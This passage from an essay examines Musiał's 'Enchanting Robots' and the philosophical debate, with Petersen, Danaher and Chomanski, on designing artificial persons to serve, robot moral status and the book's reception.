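Aupers cites the growth of neopaganism since the 1970s, which is some evidence of an actual increase, but neopagans are a minority with explicit spiritual commitments. To show that ordinary people animate objects more than their grandparents did, one would want to repeat the same questions or experiments over decades. Subbotsky's work points towards constancy, as he thinks that everyone believes in magic at some level and that the belief will persist whatever science does. Smith quotes Musiał as saying that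 re-enchantment "belongs to human nature", which fits poorly with a recent rise.

The available comparisons between countries, though a poor substitute for historical evidence, do not support the idea that magical thinking compensates for too much modernity. In *Do cultural factors affect causal beliefs?*, Subbotsky and Quinteros (2002) repeated the box experiment in rural Mexico, where participants with little schooling expressed more belief in magic than the British participants had. When their own hands were at risk, the British behaved much like the Mexicans. A larger comparison, described in the University of Melbourne's *Culture a predictor for magical beliefs, research shows*, found that magical beliefs are more common in less wealthy countries. The researchers suggest that people with little control over their lives look to magic for order. This supports Musiał's point about insecurity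 but casts doubt on the idea that the most disenchanted societies produce the most magical thinking.

Historians have also questioned the premise that modernity disenchanted the world. Josephson-Storm argues in *The Myth of Disenchantment* that attempts to suppress magic failed more often than they succeeded. In an introduction to the book published by The Immanent Frame (2017), Josephson-Storm adds that belief in spirits remains widespread and that modernity's break with the past is a myth. *Disenchantment Talk*, published by Genealogies of Modernity, makes the milder claim that the last few centuries show cycles of disenchantment and re-enchantment, with spiritualism flourishing in the nineteenth century. A rise since 1970 could then be part of another such cycle.

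Musiał can accept much of this, since he already holds that disenchantment was incomplete. The idea of compensation is harder for him to keep, because a society that never lost its magic has nothing to compensate for. His best reply may be to ask, as Josephson-Storm does, how a Europe full of mesmerists and spiritualists came to believe it was disenchanted. People who wrongly think they have lost something can still miss it. That would explain a longing for enchantment, but it would make re-enchantment a change in how Westerners see themselves more than in how they think about robots.

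## Robot rights, designed persons and the book's reception

According to its abstract, the last chapter of *Enchanting Robots* discusses the meaning of life under rampant automation and a possible new eugenics of robot persons. These issues could arise together, since machines able to take over all human work might also be sophisticated enough to count as persons.

Musiał mentions the meaning of life again in *Can we design artificial persons without being manipulative?* (2024, published online in 2022), as one of several human goods, along with employment, that he thinks people should weigh before building artificial persons. In *Designing People to Serve* (2011), the philosopher Steve Petersen answers one version of the worry, that people would grow soft if others did their chores. He says that if hard labour were good for its own sake, people should already be washing their clothes in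 a stream and beating them with rocks. That is fair, but many people would miss doing work that others need, even though they don't miss washing clothes that way.

Eugenics is the attempt to control which traits people are born with. Choosing a vacuum cleaner's traits is ordinary engineering, but if the machine is a person, its maker decides what someone will be like before they exist. Musiał had already developed this objection in *Designing (artificial) people to serve* (2017), a reply to Petersen. The argument that follows comes from that paper, not from the book.

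### A person who loves laundry

In this debate, an artificial person is a hypothetical artificial being with a moral status comparable to a typical human's. Petersen imagines a "Person-o-Matic", a machine that builds such persons out of metal or DNA at the press of a button, with whatever inborn desires the customer selects. One button produces someone who gets as much pleasure from the look and smell of freshly folded laundry as humans get from a fine meal. Petersen argues that pressing this button may be permissible.

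Petersen works up to the laundry button gradually. A couple who cannot conceive might use the machine to combine their DNA, which seems no worse than in vitro fertilization. They might ask for a child who is not tempted by tobacco or who takes unusual pleasure in mathematics, traits that many parents already try to encourage in other ways. Another customer might order someone who most enjoys making other people happy. That person is already a kind of servant, and Petersen finds no principled reason to allow this design but forbid a person who loves doing laundry.

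In his main argument, Petersen imagines that natural selection, over hundreds of millions of years, had produced humans with unusually strong desires to do art or science. They would be as free as people are now, and it would not be wrong to give birth to one. The Person-o-Matic could make a molecular copy of such a human today. Anyone who says the copy lacks autonomy must hold that autonomy depends on how a person came into existence, even when the result is exactly the same. Petersen finds that hard to believe, and applies the same reasoning to servants.

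Mark Walker, whom Petersen quotes, objects that a robot nanny built to want only to look after its owner's children would be a "happy slave", unable to choose its own plan of life. Petersen replies that the laundry lover pursues its own ends while serving someone else's, so nobody uses it merely as a means. It could also reflect on its desires, as any person can, and might reason itself out of washing as Gandhi reasoned himself out of eating. It would then be wrong to make it carry on. But Petersen admits that this may be about as unlikely as humans giving up food and sex. Gandhi also had a cause he cared about more than food, and it is largely up to the laundry lover's designer whether it has anything comparable.

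Petersen uses the non-identity problem, a puzzle about choices that determine who will exist, to answer the objection that such a life is a poor one. Had the customer pressed the button for a sculptor, a different person would have come into being, so the laundry lover cannot complain of having missed a better life. Petersen grants that it may be worse to make the laundry lover instead of the sculptor, but making both only adds another worthwhile life to the world. If that were wrong, he argues, people should also prevent the births of animals, whose pleasures are even humbler.

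However, he thinks nobody should make a person who longs to kill, who will predictably be miserable, or who craves tasks that are dangerous for them. He sometimes cannot shake the feeling that there is something "ethically fishy" even about the buttons he defends. He gives this feeling little weight because gut reactions to beings unlike ourselves have a poor record.

### Musiał's reply

John Danaher, the philosopher whose test for robot deception Musiał later criticized, discusses the exchange in *The Ethics of Designing People* (2019), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions. He reconstructs the part of Petersen's case that Musiał attacks as follows:

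1. If there is no important difference between conceiving and raising a natural person and designing and programming an artificial one, nobody can object to artificial persons on the grounds that someone designed them.
2. There is no important difference.
3. Therefore, nobody can object to artificial persons on those grounds.

Petersen makes two comparisons to support the claim that there is no difference. Evolution has programmed humans too, though slowly and indirectly, and parents deliberately steer their children, for instance by taking them to church or training them for the family business.

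Musiał accepts neither comparison. He models his reply on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who feared that genetic selection would change how human beings understand themselves. According to *Etyka gatunku Jürgena Habermasa jako propozycja uregulowania biotechnologicznego postępu*, a Polish article on Habermas's ethics of the species, people understand themselves both as sole authors of their own lives and as members of a society in which relations are symmetrical. Habermas thinks that a universal morality needs this self-understanding, and that the self-understanding cannot survive if some people choose others' genes before birth.

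Musiał's point about authorship is easiest to see by comparing the laundry lover with a boy whose parents own a laundry and want him to take it over. The boy can argue with them or leave home, and if he stays he may learn to like the trade, whereas the designer fixes the laundry lover's preferences before there is anyone to object. A designed trait also differs from an unwelcome one inherited by chance. Danaher mentions that he is shorter than he would like to be but does not resent his parents for it. On Musiał's view, he would have more to resent if they had chosen his height.

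The contrast between designing a person and raising one is less sharp than Musiał needs. Parents choose a child's first language, and often its religion, before the child can reply. Still, most children develop other desires that they can weigh against their parents' wishes, and a person designed to love laundry with a desire as strong as hunger might not.

Equality is a separate problem. Habermas held that people can relate as equals only if their natural endowments came from chance rather than another person's decision. The laundry lover knows that somebody made it for a purpose and that most other people have no such maker. As Danaher explains, Musiał thinks it may therefore count as inferior to people who are free to choose their ends, or may feel inferior and be treated worse. Religious believers might reply that God designed everyone, but that would put everyone in the same position,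 whereas artificial servants would live among many people whom nobody had designed.

These arguments hold up better against Petersen's duplicate than a bare appeal to free will, because they concern relations between people. Two molecularly identical persons can have different histories, and only one of them may owe its desires to a customer. But if the harm came only from knowing this, a manufacturer could prevent it by keeping the laundry lover ignorant, and that would be little improvement. Musiał's objection therefore has to rest on the unequal relation itself, not just on how the designed person feels about it.

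### Abilities and purposes

Danaher doubts that nature makes anyone the author of their own life. He argues that if evolution and culture shape people's desires anyway, the lack of an identifiable designer does not make those desires more authentic. He suggests that it might be more reassuring to learn that someone designed you than that you are the product of dumb luck. That depends on the designer's purpose, since it would not be very reassuring to learn that you were made to do a customer's chores.

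Danaher concedes that it might be wrong to create a person who really wants to do your ironing, and that finding this out could damage the person's sense of autonomy and equality. But he blames the specific purpose, not design itself. He argues that a designer could instead aim for intelligence, foresight and imagination, and leave the person to decide what to do with them, as he thinks good parents do. He therefore rejects the suggestion at the end of Musiał's paper that the only ethical way to create an artificial person is to specify none of its features.

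The distinction between giving people abilities and giving them a purpose is a good one, because it rules out creating a person designed to love laundry but still allows some artificial people. It does not fully answer the point about equality, since a brilliant designed person would still be brilliant because someone ordered it. Danaher expects a different inequality in that case, with ordinary humans feeling disadvantaged.

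He has another, weaker reply. Anyone able to design a person could probably also reprogram one, so an artificial person who disliked its purpose could have it removed. But one successfully designed to love doing laundry would not dislike that purpose, and it would decide whether to change based on the desires its manufacturer gave it.

### The designer's attitude

Petersen's non-identity argument makes it hard to object on the laundry lover's behalf, because the laundry lover is glad to exist and could not have had any other life. In 2019 the philosopher Bartek Chomanski avoided this problem by considering the designer's character. As Musiał recounts in *Can we design artificial persons without being manipulative?*, Chomanski allows that an artificial servant could be autonomous on some accounts, and that making one might do no net harm. He still thinks making one is wrong, because the designer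 displays the vice of manipulativeness.

Chomanski takes his account of this vice from Marcia Baron, who develops it from Aristotle. Manipulative people are too ready to arrange matters to get the behavior they want from others. A designer who gives a servant an overwhelming desire to do laundry leaves it with one realistic career and disregards its capacity to weigh reasons. This shows a bad attitude even if the servant has no grounds for complaint.

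In his paper, Musiał accepts the argument and extends it to designers who do not want servants. An artificial launderer, for example, might earn wages, have interests outside work and be free to change employers or quit. Its makers would have steered it less, but they would still need it to want a job, since otherwise they would make no money from it. Musiał concludes that they are manipulative too, though less so. He thinks parents can avoid this by explaining and persuading, whereas a designer cannot persuade someone who does not yet exist.

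Musiał sees two ways to avoid manipulativeness altogether. Designers could give an artificial person no inborn desires, or have an algorithm choose the person's desires unpredictably. In either case, the person would also need to be able to reflect on its desires and change them. It might still love laundry as much as Petersen's servant does, but nobody would have intended it to.

Musiał acknowledges that the algorithm might select a desire to make others suffer, and that a designer who excluded that desire would be steering the person again. He allows that preventing suffering could justify some manipulation, and that upbringing might restrain a cruel artificial person as it restrains cruel humans. He does not say that anyone should build these random persons. They would pursue their own aims, like other people, and would make human life more complicated instead of easier.

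It is also unclear whether giving an artificial person random desires shows more respect than choosing them. If a designer wrongs an artificial person by installing a desire without consulting its reason, installing a random desire ignores its reason just as completely. Danaher noted in 2019 that leaving children's traits to chance can look reckless when there is an alternative. It seems clear that a decent person would, for example, design someone not to be cruel.

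Philosophers still raise the older objection that Chomanski set aside. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that designing AI systems with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, worry especially about a human-grade AI built to sacrifice itself cheerfully for its makers' benefit. Petersen's ban on dangerous cravings would rule out some of these cases, but not a servant who gives up everything except its safety.

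### Who counts as a person

All these arguments assume that the machine is a person. Musiał (2024) considers how anyone could tell whether it is. His Polish paper, *Etyczny behawioryzm i zwrot relacyjny jako dwa przejawy antyantropocentryzmu* ("Ethical behaviourism and the relational turn as two manifestations of anti-anthropocentrism"), concerns moral status, which a robot would have if people could owe it something for its own sake. On the orthodox view, moral status depends on properties such as consciousness and emotion. Critics answer that there is no agreement on how to define these properties, which of them matter or how to detect them in a machine.

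Danaher's alternative is ethical behaviourism, the view that a robot has moral status if it behaves roughly like a being that already has it. Anyone who denies the robot this status must reconsider whether such behaviour justifies the other being's status. Danaher relies on behaviour here for the same reason as in his test for deception. He also holds that a being's origin is irrelevant, so a laundry lover that behaved like a person would have a person's moral status even if its designer had acted wrongly in making it.

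Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel developed the other alternative, the relational turn. On this view, a robot's moral status depends on how people relate to it and experience it. A family that treated its laundry robot as one of the household would be giving it moral standing, without first establishing what went on inside it.

Musiał argues that both views deny humans their special place, behaviourism by disregarding the inner qualities that supposedly set them apart and the relational turn by attributing those qualities to robots as well. He regards the relational turn as a renewed defence of magical thinking, because it treats experience as having no deeper reality behind it and accepts people's impression that a robot is alive. In a footnote, he links his reading of the two views to disenchantment and re-enchantment. He leaves open which view is right and concludes that both illustrate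 wider tendencies in contemporary culture.

The paper thus gives a concrete example of what the book calls magical thinking in people's reflections about robots. But the charge may not fit Coeckelbergh and Gunkel well. Puzio (2024), in *Not Relational Enough?*, describes their position as an "as-if" approach, in which people treat robots as if they had mental capacities and may claim moral consideration for them without believing that they are conscious. Someone who says "as if" still distinguishes appearance from reality, which a person in a state of syncretism does not do. Puzio and Musiał also both worry that people experience the same robot differently, so that a laundry robot could be a member of the family in one house and an appliance in another.

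### How readers received the book

Smith's June 2019 review of *Enchanting Robots* is favourable throughout. Smith praises Musiał as "even handed" and places him between enthusiasts who are not critical enough and skeptics who are too critical. Smith calls the book "pathfinding" and recommends it to robot engineers as well as to scholars of disability and the medical humanities.

As Smith describes it, the book is nevertheless quite favourable to magical thinking, which supposedly benefits individuals and their communities and can lead to "ethical and equitable" relations between humans and robots. Musiał declares himself neutral about such relations, but not about magic. A skeptic would still ask whether people should have relationships with robots at all before discussing how to make them equitable.

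Some of the warmth may be Smith's own. Smith defines magical thinking as an ability to use imagination to give others human qualities, and so form meaningful connections with the non-human world. That sounds more like imagination than a failure to separate the real from the unreal, and it is much easier to approve of. Smith does not ask whether the evidence supports the book's claims about magic.

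Zdziebłowski's article for the Polish Press Agency's science service makes the book sound gloomier. The warning it reports does not mention magic except in the book's title, though the article does quote Musiał on animism, which he says Christianity largely pushed out of the West. The article also reports that supporters of robot rights point out that rights for slaves, women and animals once seemed absurd too. That is a good reason not to dismiss robot rights out of hand, but slaves, women and animals could all suffer when denied rights, and whether a robot can suffer is the point in dispute.

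Independent criticism of the book is scarce, and outside work that builds on its argument is hard to find. The clearest later use is in Musiał's own paper with Malinowska, which draws on the book for its cultural explanation. Danaher's post appeared less than two months after the book but deals only with the 2017 paper. Puzio discusses Japanese techno-animism and soldiers' grief for their Packbots, both close to Musiał's interests, but does not mention him. The book's account of syncretism has therefore had little outside scrutiny, though specialists in anthropology and psychology, on which it relies, would be well placed to judge it.
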